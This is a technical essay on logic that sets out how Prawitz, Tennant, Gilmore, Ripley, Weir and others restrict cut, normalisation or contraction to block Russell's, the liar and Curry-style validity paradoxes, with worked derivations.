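Gentzen's method of eliminating cuts relied on formulas getting shorter, which naive comprehension prevents. This argument relies only on the proof being finite, so it still works with naive comprehension. It also covers Curry's paradox when P is a simple sentence such as "Paris is in Peru", because no rule introduces that sentence either.

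*On the Set Theory of Fitch-Prawitz* (Honsell, Lenisa and colleagues, 2016) extends the system to classical logic by adding a rule that infers A if ¬A leads to ⊥. To keep the system consistent, the paper also counts it as a detour when an elimination rule takes apart a conclusion of the new rule.

### Theorems that cannot be used together

N is a normal proof, so R ∉ R is a theorem. Adding one set introduction to N gives a normal proof of R ∈ R, so R ∈ R is also a theorem, as is the conjunction of the two. But ⊥ is not a theorem. Since ¬A means A → ⊥ in this system, modus ponens is not admissible, because applying it to R ∈ R and R ∉ R would make ⊥ a theorem.

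Modus ponens is still one of the system's rules, and the one-step proof of B from the assumptions A and A → B is normal. The rule is therefore derivable but not admissible. This can't happen in ordinary systems, because adding a correct step to the end of a correct proof always gives another correct proof.

Explosion fails in the same way. The system proves "if R ∈ R and R ∉ R, then Paris is in Peru", and it proves the antecedent, but we can't combine the two proofs. It also proves that R ∈ R and R ∉ R are not both the case, although it proves both. Like Priest's theory, the system contains contradictions without being trivial, but Prawitz's condition doesn't imply that any contradiction is true.

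The main drawback is that validity now depends on the whole proof. According to nLab's *axiom of full comprehension*, the proofs of two lemmas may each be valid even though their combination is not. If one mathematician publishes R ∈ R and another publishes R ∉ R, neither has made a mistake, and nothing in either proof shows that the two results can't be combined.

Mathematicians usually cite a lemma without repeating its proof, which amounts to treating it as an axiom. This is unsafe here, even for something the system has already proved. Suppose we add R ∉ R as an axiom:

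1. R ∉ R (axiom)
2. R ∈ R (from 1, by set introduction)
3. ⊥ (from 1 and 2, by "not"-elimination)

Line 1 no longer comes from an introduction, so this proof is normal and the theory becomes trivial.

We can relax the condition and accept any proof that becomes normal when we remove its detours. We can then use many lemmas in the ordinary way. But we have to check each combination of lemmas, and when a combination fails, removing the detours may never end.

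Choi doubts that the condition solves the paradoxes. The condition would be well justified if every valid proof could be made normal, as Gentzen's account of the rules suggests, but Choi finds this established only for particular systems. Choi also asks why ⊥ should be the only unacceptable conclusion. Prawitz's system proves both R ∈ R and R ∉ R, and someone who objects to any contradiction will object to this one.

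### Mathematics and software

Honsell and colleagues show that the theory can define every function that a program can compute, including those that have no value for some inputs. It has a fixed-point theorem like Shirahata's, which gives, for example, a set of pairs that contains ⟨0, 1⟩ and also contains ⟨n + 1, (n + 1) × m⟩ whenever it contains ⟨n, m⟩. This set represents the factorial function.

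As in Grishin's theory, adding extensionality makes ⊥ provable. Honsell and colleagues recover part of extensionality in a slightly stronger theory by grouping sets whose members match, whose members' members match, and so on. The groups behave like extensional sets, but comprehension for them is no longer naive, because it covers only "generalised positive formulas", which limit the use of "not" and "if".

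This theory is well suited to computer assistance because whole proofs must be checked. *Implementing Cantor's Paradise* (Honsell, Lenisa and Scagnetto, 2016) describes a proof assistant that puts a "lock" on each result of modus ponens, marking it as valid only if its proof passes the test. Users can keep reasoning with locked results and run the tests together later, which is closer to how mathematicians work than checking each step immediately.

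*Gluing together Proof Environments* (2015) explains that checking whether each proof is normalisable isn't enough when proofs can contain assumptions. For example, the step from the assumptions R ∈ R and R ∉ R to ⊥ is normal, but it stops being normalisable once we replace the assumptions with their proofs. The software therefore has a separate kind of judgement for assumptions, and the proof rules can't use these judgements directly.

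### Tennant's test for a genuine paradox

In 1982 the philosopher Neil Tennant proposed that the endless removal of detours is what distinguishes a genuine paradox from an ordinary refutation. As Choi formulates the test, a proof is paradoxical if it meets these conditions:

- It ends in ⊥.
- It uses inferences that lead from a sentence to its own negation and back, which Tennant called "id est" inferences.
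- Removing its detours never ends.

The proof may depend on assumptions, since Tennant accepted Kripke's point that the facts can make an ordinary sentence paradoxical. The process also need not return to the same proof. In 1995 Tennant extended the test to Yablo's infinite list of sentences, where the process goes on forever without repeating.

The test explains why the barber is less troubling than Russell's set. Let A be "The barber shaves himself". The story gives us A → ¬A and ¬A → A, and the proof of absurdity looks just like Russell's, with these conditionals in place of the rules for sets. Let M be the proof of ¬A that assumes A, infers ¬A from it, reaches ⊥ and drops the assumption. After we remove the detour through "not", the proof is:

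1. ¬A (by M)
2. A (from 1 and ¬A → A)
3. ¬A (from 2 and A → ¬A)
4. ¬A (by M)
5. A (from 4 and ¬A → A)
6. ⊥ (from 3 and 5, by "not"-elimination)

This proof is normal because the two conditionals are assumptions, so using them doesn't eliminate anything an earlier step introduced. It is an ordinary refutation of the story, and the process ends after one step.

### Loops without a paradox

Jan Ekman argued in the 1990s that the barber's proof still contains a redundancy. Lines 1 to 3 go from ¬A to A and back to ¬A, so we could delete lines 2 and 3 and use line 1 instead. But then "not"-introduction at the end of M comes directly before "not"-elimination again, and we are back at the original proof. If we allow this new reduction, the process loops, and an argument that uses only ordinary rules for "if" and "not" seems to count as a paradox by Tennant's test.

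Schroeder-Heister and Tranchini (2017) reply that the new reduction isn't legitimate. Removing a detour is supposed to give a more direct version of the same proof, and Ekman's reduction would make every two proofs of a sentence the same. Suppose that D₁ and D₂ are different proofs of B:

1. Assume B, ignore the assumption, and prove B by D₂. Conditional proof then gives B → B.
2. Apply this conditional to D₁ by modus ponens, which gives B.
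3. Apply to this result the usual proof of B → B, which assumes B and returns it.

This derivation goes from B to B and back to B, so Ekman's reduction leaves D₁. But line 1 does not use its assumption, so removing the detours in the ordinary way leaves D₂. D₁ and D₂ would therefore be the same proof. By the same argument, all the known proofs of Pythagoras's theorem would be the same proof.

*What are acceptable reductions?* (2023) adds an objection based on proof terms. Written as a term, Ekman's reduction turns y(xt) into t, where x and y stand for the two conditionals. This is harmless when the consequent of y is the sentence that t proves. But the term would look the same if the consequent of y were some third sentence, and reducing it would then turn a proof of one sentence into a proof of another.

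As a different remedy, Tennant reformulated the elimination rules. Given A → B and A, the general rule for "if" lets us infer any sentence that follows from B, instead of B itself. In a 2024 chapter, Schroeder-Heister and Tranchini respond that these rules only hide the redundancy. The loop returns once we add reductions that remove hidden redundancies.

Choi agrees that Tennant's remedy fails, but also objects to the test of identity, because whether a reduction passes depends on the system it belongs to. Choi instead judges a reduction by what it does, and rejects Ekman's because it creates detours. In the barber's case, Ekman's reduction turns a normal proof into one that isn't normal.

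Marcel Crabbé's example is harder to dismiss, because its reductions loop exactly as those for Russell's set do. It is the proof, from Zermelo's separation axiom, that the set r = {x ∈ z : x ∉ x} is not a member of z. Most mathematicians accept this proof, which differs from Russell's in carrying along the assumption r ∈ z. The rules for separation alone allow no normal proof of the result. By the argument above, a normal proof of ⊥ from r ∈ z would have to apply an elimination rule to r ∈ z, and there is no such rule when z is an arbitrary set.

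Tennant's test would thus count the standard proof that no set contains everything as paradoxical, and Prawitz's condition would reject it. The loop is arguably no surprise, since this proof contains Russell's argument. But if the same looping pattern of reasoning can occur in a sound refutation, something else must distinguish the paradoxes.

### Paradoxes without a loop

Susan Rogerson raised the opposite objection, that the test misses some paradoxes. Her example is a classical proof of Curry's paradox. Let c be {x : x ∈ x → ⊥}, and treat c ∉ c and c ∈ c → ⊥ as separate sentences with their own rules. In Choi's slightly adapted version, the proof is:

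1. c ∉ c (assumption)
2. c ∈ c (assumption)
3. ⊥ (from 1 and 2, by "not"-elimination)
4. c ∈ c → ⊥ (from 3, by conditional proof, dropping assumption 2)
5. c ∈ c (from 4, by set introduction)
6. ⊥ (from 1 and 5, by "not"-elimination)
7. c ∈ c (from 6, by classical reductio, dropping assumption 1)
8. c ∈ c → ⊥ (from 7, by set elimination)
9. ⊥ (from 8 and a second copy of the proof of line 7, by modus ponens)

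The set elimination at line 8 comes after classical reductio instead of a set introduction, so none of the usual reductions applies. The proof doesn't loop, and it isn't paradoxical by Tennant's test. But if we count the step from line 7 to line 8 as a detour, the proof isn't normal, so a suitably strict version of Prawitz's condition still excludes it.

Tennant responded in 2015 that genuine paradoxes are never strictly classical, and that classical reductio conceals the loop. Choi argues that a different rule is responsible. Some proofs of the liar and Curry's paradox don't loop even though they don't use classical reductio, and some proofs of the liar use it and do loop.

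According to Choi, the process stops early when a proof contains a word whose introduction and elimination rules don't match. Arthur Prior's invented connective "tonk" is an extreme case. From A we may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" we may infer B. We can then derive any sentence from any other in two steps, and the detour through "tonk" can't be removed because there is no direct proof of B from A. Choi therefore requires a proof to use only matching, or "harmonious", rules before we apply Tennant's test to it.

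If we add a reduction for classical reductio that Gunnar Stålmarck proposed in 1991, Rogerson's proof reduces further and then loops. Here too, whether a proof counts as paradoxical depends partly on which reductions we allow, so the test needs an independent account of which reductions are legitimate.

This approach also needs an independent standard for which paradoxes are genuine. Tennant later argued that Russell's paradox isn't genuine, although the test was modelled on the loop in that paradox. Choi replies that the same argument would exclude the liar.

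### Gilmore's atomic starting points

The computer scientist Paul Gilmore restricted where a proof may start. In *Natural deduction based set theories* (1986), he stated comprehension as two rules of deduction instead of an axiom, and regarded them as part of an extended classical logic rather than as further truths about sets. But Prawitz's rules for sets have much the same form and still lead to absurdity if we accept every proof, so replacing the axiom with rules can't be enough to prevent it.

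The further restriction concerns identity, the rule A ⊢ A. According to *Formulations of NaDSet* (1991), the consistency of Gilmore's later system NaDSet depends on taking A ⊢ A as an axiom only when A is atomic, meaning that it has no structure for the rules to work on. For other sentences, we must derive A ⊢ A from atomic cases.

We can prove that most sentences follow from themselves by starting from simpler statements. For "7 is a member of the set of primes", these are the statements about 7 that define being prime. But this method fails for R ∈ R. Using the rules for sets, we can derive R ∈ R ⊢ R ∈ R from R ∉ R ⊢ R ∉ R, but using the rules for "not", we derive that in turn from R ∈ R ⊢ R ∈ R, which is what we wanted to prove. We never reach an atomic case, just as the liar sentence never gets a value at any of Kripke's stages.

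Russell's derivation therefore lacks its first line. But we also can't infer R ∈ R from itself, or assert "if R ∈ R, then R ∈ R". The restriction is awkward to state in natural deduction, where we can normally assume any sentence, and *Formulations of NaDSet* is mainly about how to state it there.

Schroeder-Heister argues more generally for limited restrictions of this kind. We can block many paradoxes by restricting certain uses of just one of identity, contraction or cut. He prefers this to rejecting contraction everywhere, as Grishin and Zardini do, because ordinary mathematical reasoning needs contraction.

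## Giving up the chaining of proofs, and paradoxes about validity

Prawitz's system proves both R ∈ R and R ∉ R but allows no proof that combines them. Ripley (2013), in *Paradoxes and failures of cut*, reaches a similar position on truth. The theory keeps naive truth and every inference of classical logic and drops only the cut rule, so what follows from a theorem need not be a theorem.

### Assertion, denial and the liar

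Ripley explains ⊢ in terms of what people may assert and deny. Suppose someone asserts that Melbourne is bigger than Brisbane and that Brisbane is bigger than Darwin, but denies that Melbourne is bigger than Darwin. Ripley calls this combination "out of bounds", because it conflicts with the meaning of "bigger". A ⊢ B means that it is out of bounds to assert A and deny B.

On this reading, either side of ⊢ can be empty. ⊢ A means it is out of bounds to deny A, and A ⊢ means it is out of bounds to assert A. The right side can also hold several sentences, so ⊢ A, B means it is out of bounds to deny both. If ⊢ held with nothing on either side, it would be out of bounds to assert nothing and deny nothing. By weakening, every other combination of assertions and denials would then be out of bounds.

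The liar needs two kinds of rule. First, we can move a sentence across ⊢ if we put "not" in front of it. If it is out of bounds to assert A, it is out of bounds to deny ¬A, and if it is out of bounds to deny A, it is out of bounds to assert ¬A. Second, naive truth lets us replace A with T⟨A⟩ on either side. Let L be the sentence ¬T⟨L⟩:

1. L ⊢ L (identity)
2. T⟨L⟩ ⊢ L (from 1, by naive truth)
3. ⊢ ¬T⟨L⟩, L (from 2, by the rule for "not")
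4. ⊢ L (from 3, by contraction, since ¬T⟨L⟩ is L)
5. L ⊢ T⟨L⟩ (from 1, by naive truth)
6. L, ¬T⟨L⟩ ⊢ (from 5, by the rule for "not")
7. L ⊢ (from 6, by contraction)
8. ⊢ (from 4 and 7, by cut: **Ripley's theory stops before this line**)

Lines 4 and 7 rule out both denying L and asserting it. This is odd but harmless, and only cut makes it lead to triviality. Without cut, we can't reach line 8, because no axiom is empty on both sides and no other rule removes the last remaining sentence.

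Cut here is the principle that we can extend any acceptable set of assertions and denials by either asserting A or denying A. Greg Restall defends it by arguing that to deny A is to rule A out. If we can't assert A, it is already ruled out, so denying it should be acceptable. Ripley replies that a denial can have other effects. Denying that Melbourne is bigger than Darwin also prevents us from asserting both of the other claims about the cities, so we can't conclude that a denial is acceptable just because the matching assertion isn't.

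### Classical inferences and their limits

Ripley (2012), in *Conservatively Extending Classical Logic with Transparent Truth*, had already shown that the theory keeps all classical inferences, even for sentences that contain "true". These inferences include excluded middle, explosion, contraction for the conditional, and modus ponens in the form A, A → B ⊢ B. Conditional proof, reductio and proof by cases also hold. But we can't infer ⊢ B from ⊢ A → B and ⊢ A, because that step needs cut.

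Giving up chaining also blocks Curry's paradox. Let E be the sentence T⟨E⟩ → P. The theory proves T⟨E⟩ ⊢ P and ⊢ T⟨E⟩, but we can't chain the two to get ⊢ P. The rules never remove the word "true" from a proof once it has appeared, so any theorem without that word is already a theorem of classical logic. If P is "Paris is in Peru", which is not a theorem of classical logic, then P can't be proved any other way either.

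Keeping the classical conditional avoids a problem with the word "all". Theories that reject contraction for the conditional often use that conditional to express "All As are Bs". When they do, "All As are Bs" doesn't follow from "All As are such that all As are Bs". Ripley finds this hard to make sense of, since only the As could matter to whether all As are Bs.

Kripke's fixed points, which leave some sentences undefined, give an independent picture of why chaining fails. They support three logics, depending on what an inference must guarantee:

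| Logic | If all the premises are | the conclusion must be |
|---|---|---|
| Kripke's | true | true |
| Priest's LP, with "both" for "undefined" | not simply false | not simply false |
| Ripley's | true | not false |

Ripley's logic has a higher standard for premises than for conclusions. L is always undefined, so it follows from "0 = 0". L is therefore never true, so "Paris is in Peru" follows from it. But "Paris is in Peru" doesn't follow from "0 = 0", because "0 = 0" is true and "Paris is in Peru" is false.

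Ripley matches the two standards with two kinds of assertion and denial. We can tolerantly assert a sentence when we can't strictly deny it, and tolerantly deny it when we can't strictly assert it. Since we can't strictly assert or deny L, we can tolerantly do both. On this view, gap theorists assert strictly and deny tolerantly, while dialetheists assert tolerantly and deny strictly, so each group is partly right about L.

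### Can there be proof without chaining?

People usually prove a theorem so they can use it later. If we can't always use a theorem as a premise, it is doubtful whether its derivation should count as a proof.

Ripley has two replies. The first is that our good experience with chains of reasoning comes entirely from cases where cut is safe. Cut is safe when neither of the derivations we join uses the rules for "true", when the lemma meets Kripke's standard, or when the step from the lemma to the conclusion meets LP's. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues likewise find in *Reaching transparent truth* that chaining fails only in paradoxical cases. The second reply is that we can still apply the theory's rules, as many times as we like, to inferences we have already proved.

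The first reply covers most everyday reasoning, but we have to know that a lemma isn't paradoxical before we rely on it. Kripke's example of Jones and Nixon shows that whether a lemma is paradoxical can depend on facts we don't have. Gentzen's theorem that cut is dispensable covers pure logic but not Peano arithmetic, so a theory of truth for arithmetic also needs some restricted form of cut. The second reply answers only part of the objection, because someone who has proved A usually wants to argue from A, not just derive more facts about what follows from what.

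Zardini (2022), in *The Final Cut*, objects that some of the theory's results, such as the theorem L ∧ ¬L, seem repugnant by themselves, even if nothing more follows from them. Ripley can answer that a theorem is only something we may not strictly deny, but then being a theorem is a weaker status than it is in classical logic.

### Weir's restriction on shared assumptions

Weir (1999), in *Naïve Set Theory, Paraconsistency and Indeterminacy*, restricts chaining less severely, in a theory with naive comprehension. A sentence is determinate if it is either true or false. Some rules with two premises, including modus ponens and the step from A and ¬A to absurdity, carry a condition: if both premises depend on the same assumption, that assumption must be determinate. Let ρ be Russell's sentence R ∈ R:

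1. ρ ↔ ¬ρ (comprehension)
2. ρ (assumption)
3. ¬ρ (from 1 and 2)
4. ρ is determinate (assumption)
5. ⊥ (from 2 and 3: **both depend on line 2, so this step needs line 4**)
6. ¬ρ (from 5, dropping assumption 2)
7. ρ (from 1 and 6)
8. It is determinate whether ρ is determinate (assumption)
9. ⊥ (from 6 and 7: **both depend on line 4, so this step needs line 8**)

The contradiction now depends on lines 4 and 8. If line 8 holds, the argument just shows that ρ isn't determinate.

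Contraction-free theories also block the derivation at line 5, because that line uses line 2 twice. Weir allows repeated use of any determinate assumption, so ordinary mathematical reasoning is unchanged once we add axioms stating that the sentences of mathematics are determinate. Adding these axioms recovers all of standard set theory, if that theory is consistent. Weir proposes adding as many axioms about determinacy as consistency permits, but that doesn't give us a method for finding them.

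Weir also keeps the simplest kind of chaining, the rule that if A ⊢ B and B ⊢ C, then A ⊢ C. This rule fails in Ripley's theory when A is "0 = 0", B is L and C is "Paris is in Peru". But Weir gives up cut with several premises. For example, ρ ∧ ¬ρ yields both ρ and ¬ρ, and together they yield absurdity. Absurdity still doesn't follow from ρ ∧ ¬ρ, because the derivations of ρ and ¬ρ would both depend on that one indeterminate assumption.

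Weir tries to prove, inside naive set theory, that the rules are sound, but the restriction blocks the usual proof. To show that A and ¬A together entail everything, we would normally assume that both are true and derive an absurdity. This uses the single assumption of their joint truth twice, which the rules forbid for ρ. Weir has to revise the definition of validity and turns to a logic with infinitely long formulas.

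### A sentence about its own validity

Validity leads to paradox more directly when a sentence is about an inference from itself, as in "The inference from this sentence to 'Paris is in Peru' is valid". *Two flavors of Curry's paradox* (Beall and Murzi 2011, published in a journal in 2013) derives a paradox from such sentences. Bruno Whittle and Lionel Shapiro had noticed it independently. Michael Clark attributes a similar argument to Pseudo-Scotus, a medieval author: "This argument is valid. Therefore, 1 + 1 = 3."

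Let Val⟨A, B⟩ be the sentence that the inference from A to B is valid. Two rules seem to follow from what "valid" means:

- Validity proof: if A ⊢ B, then ⊢ Val⟨A, B⟩.
- Validity detachment: A, Val⟨A, B⟩ ⊢ B.

Now let J be the sentence Val⟨J, P⟩:

1. J, Val⟨J, P⟩ ⊢ P (validity detachment)
2. J, J ⊢ P (from 1, since Val⟨J, P⟩ is J)
3. J ⊢ P (from 2, by contraction)
4. ⊢ Val⟨J, P⟩ (from 3, by validity proof)
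5. ⊢ J (from 4, since Val⟨J, P⟩ is J)
6. ⊢ P (from 3 and 5, by cut)

The derivation has the structure of Curry's paradox but contains neither "if" nor "not". It puts the earlier remedies in different positions:

| Remedy for Curry's paradox | Effect on this derivation |
|---|---|
| Change the rules for "not" | None |
| Limit conditional proof, as Field and Beall (2009) do | None, unless we also limit validity proof. Some inferences then hold although the theory doesn't count them as valid. |
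| Reject modus ponens, as Beall (2015) does | None, unless we also reject validity detachment. We then can't always draw an inference that we accept as valid. |
| Reject contraction, as Zardini does | Blocks line 3 |
| Reject cut, as Ripley does | Blocks line 6 |

Beall and Murzi find it hard to see how Val could express validity without both rules. One can also divide validity into levels, as Tarski did with truth, so that no inference is about validity at its own level. Whittle argues that a dialetheist who does this loses much of the advantage of avoiding a hierarchy for truth. Beall and Murzi don't endorse rejecting contraction, but they consider it the most natural extension of the theories that already reject it for "if".

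Theories that limit conditional proof have another problem with validity. They can't assert that valid inferences preserve truth, in the sense that Val⟨A, B⟩ → (T⟨A⟩ → T⟨B⟩). Modus ponens is a valid inference from A ∧ (A → B) to B, so together with naive truth this principle would give

(A ∧ (A → B)) → B.

Meyer, Routley and Dunn derived triviality from that conditional. Field and Beall therefore deny that valid inferences always preserve truth in this sense. In Ripley's theory, the principle that they do is a theorem, derived from validity detachment, naive truth and two uses of conditional proof.

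Rejecting cut may still not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument, due to Shapiro and Field, that needs only the first three lines. Line 3 establishes that P follows from J, which is what J means, so J seems to be true. A true sentence then has "Paris is in Peru" as a consequence, which is bad even if we can't go on to conclude that Paris is in Peru. Ripley accepts line 3, but could reply that nobody who denies P may strictly assert J, so the argument doesn't justify calling J true in the strict sense.

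### Must a theory state its own rules about rules?

Cut and conditional proof are rules for moving from inferences that hold to another that holds. Eduardo Barrio, Lucas Rosenblatt and Diego Tajer argue that a validity predicate should let a theory express which such rules it has. For example, the theory should prove "if the inference from A to B is valid, so is the inference from C to D" exactly when the second inference holds if the first does.

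Ripley's theory doesn't meet this demand. Let J₀ be the sentence that J₀ leads to absurdity. As with J, we can prove both J₀ ⊢ and ⊢ J₀. Since it is out of bounds to assert J₀, weakening lets us add any conclusion, and conditional proof then gives the following theorem:

If J₀ follows from no assumptions, and J₀ leads to absurdity, then absurdity follows from no assumptions.

The second condition is J₀ itself, which is why the proof works. But both conditions hold in Ripley's theory and the conclusion doesn't. So the theory proves that an instance of cut is valid, even though it lacks the cut rule. Barrio, Rosenblatt and Tajer find that weaker rules for Val avoid this result, but then the theory can't prove that some of its own rules are valid.

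Hlobil, in *The Cut-Free Approach and the Admissibility-Curry*, a paper from 2018, defends Ripley by showing that almost nobody can meet the demand. Suppose that a theory has a predicate Adm for admissible steps between theorems. The condition on it is that ⊢ Adm⟨A, B⟩ holds exactly when, if ⊢ A, then ⊢ B. Let Z be the sentence Adm⟨Z, P⟩:

1. Suppose that ⊢ Z.
2. Z is Adm⟨Z, P⟩, so by the condition on Adm, if ⊢ Z, then ⊢ P.
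3. So ⊢ P (from 1 and 2).
4. Without the supposition, we can conclude that if ⊢ Z, then ⊢ P.
5. By the condition on Adm, ⊢ Adm⟨Z, P⟩, which means that ⊢ Z.
6. So ⊢ P (from 4 and 5).

This argument uses ordinary logic to reason about the theory and none of the theory's own logical rules, so dropping cut or contraction from the theory does not affect it. Anyone who reasons classically about their own theory, including most of Ripley's critics, must therefore reject the demand.

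One could instead give up classical logic when describing the theory. Zardini describes a theory without contraction in its own logic, but nobody had done the same for Ripley's theory when Hlobil wrote. Hlobil argues that the proof about J₀ would probably fail if Ripley's theory were described this way, because the proof uses "J₀ leads to absurdity" as a lemma. That lemma has the same content as J₀, so we shouldn't chain proofs through it. This weakens the criticism, but it doesn't give Ripley a working account of the theory in its own logic.

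### Porter's hierarchy

Another response uses a separate validity predicate for each level of inference. Val covers inferences between sentences, Val₁ covers rules that lead from one inference to another, Val₂ covers rules about those rules, and so on. But Porter (2020) argues in *A Metainferential Hierarchy of Validity Curry Paradoxes* that we can rebuild the paradox at every level.

One way to build the first of these paradoxes is to let J₁ be the sentence that the rule from ⊢ J₁ to ⊢ P is valid, and to give Val₁ its own versions of validity proof and validity detachment:

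1. Assume the inference ⊢ J₁.
2. ⊢ P (from two uses of line 1, by detachment for Val₁)
3. The rule from ⊢ J₁ to ⊢ P is valid (from 1 and 2, by contraction).
4. ⊢ J₁ (from 3, by validity proof for Val₁)
5. ⊢ P (from 3 and 4, by cut)

Contraction and cut now apply to whole inferences instead of sentences. Ripley's theory has no cut between sentences, but it lets us use an inference we have proved to prove another, and Ripley's second reply about chaining relied on this. To block line 5 the same way the theory blocks the original paradox, Ripley would have to limit that kind of chaining too, and then repeat the restriction for Val₂ and every later predicate.

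In *Three Essays on Substructural Approaches to Semantic Paradoxes*, Porter (2023) concludes that the need for a uniform solution makes rejecting contraction or cut less attractive. Porter also presents infinite-premise versions of several paradoxes, and theories without contraction don't solve these versions. Barrio and Bezerra (2024) and Pailos (2025) have continued the debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate depends partly on which solutions treat the different levels uniformly.

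Rejecting cut at every level is uniform in that it blocks each paradox at the corresponding step. But it requires infinitely many restrictions, and we cannot, at any level, freely reuse what we have proved. If a uniform solution must deal with all the paradoxes through one change to the logic, rejecting cut between sentences is not uniform.

### Doubts about the rules for validity

Field, in *Disarming a Paradox of Validity*, sees no need to change the structural rules, because no attractive notion of validity obeys both validity proof and validity detachment. Arithmetic can't define its own truth predicate, but it can define several notions of validity, so we can simply check which rules each one obeys. Meadows (2014), in *Fixed Points for Consequence Relations*, compares two of them, with ⊢ standing for provability in Peano arithmetic:

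| Meaning of Val⟨A, B⟩ | Validity proof | Validity detachment |
|---|---|---|
| B follows from A by first-order logic alone | Fails | Holds |
| B follows from A by first-order logic and the axioms of Peano arithmetic | Holds | Fails |

Jeffrey Ketland favours the first meaning. Peano arithmetic proves 1 + 1 = 2 from 0 = 0, but logic alone doesn't, since it allows interpretations in which "+" doesn't mean addition. Under validity proof, an arithmetical inference would therefore count as purely logical. With the second meaning, if A is "0 = 0", Val⟨A, B⟩ amounts to Prov⟨B⟩, so validity detachment would allow B to be inferred from Prov⟨B⟩ in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic would then prove every B.

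A third option is to let ⊢ stand for a stronger theory that proves the soundness of the one Val describes. Detachment then holds, but validity proof fails, because the stronger theory has theorems that the weaker one lacks. Field finds this option attractive because the principles we reason with are so complex that we could probably never recognise a full statement of them as correct, so any notion of validity we can recognise will be weaker than our own reasoning.

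Field also finds a gap in the case for validity detachment. Beall and Murzi support their two rules with the principle that ⊢ Val⟨A, B⟩ holds exactly when A ⊢ B does. This lets us infer A ⊢ B once we have proved Val⟨A, B⟩. But line 1 of the derivation for J uses Val⟨J, P⟩ as an assumption, which the principle doesn't cover.

The disagreement with contraction-free theories may be partly verbal. In these theories, B follows from A ⊗ Val⟨A, B⟩, where ⊗ is the "and" that counts repeated assumptions, but not from A ∧ Val⟨A, B⟩. Field suggests we could describe this as keeping contraction and weakening validity detachment.

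Meadows tries to keep both rules by extending Kripke's stages from truth to validity. The derivation for J shows that the result can't have both rules and every structural rule without being trivial.

Field's position is harder for Ripley to adopt. As Hlobil points out, Ripley uses validity to explain what words mean, and "valid" is one of those words. A validity predicate that covered only first-order logic would leave his theory of meaning without an account of its own central term. Someone who treats validity as a technical notion with several useful definitions doesn't have this problem and can choose between the two rules according to the definition.
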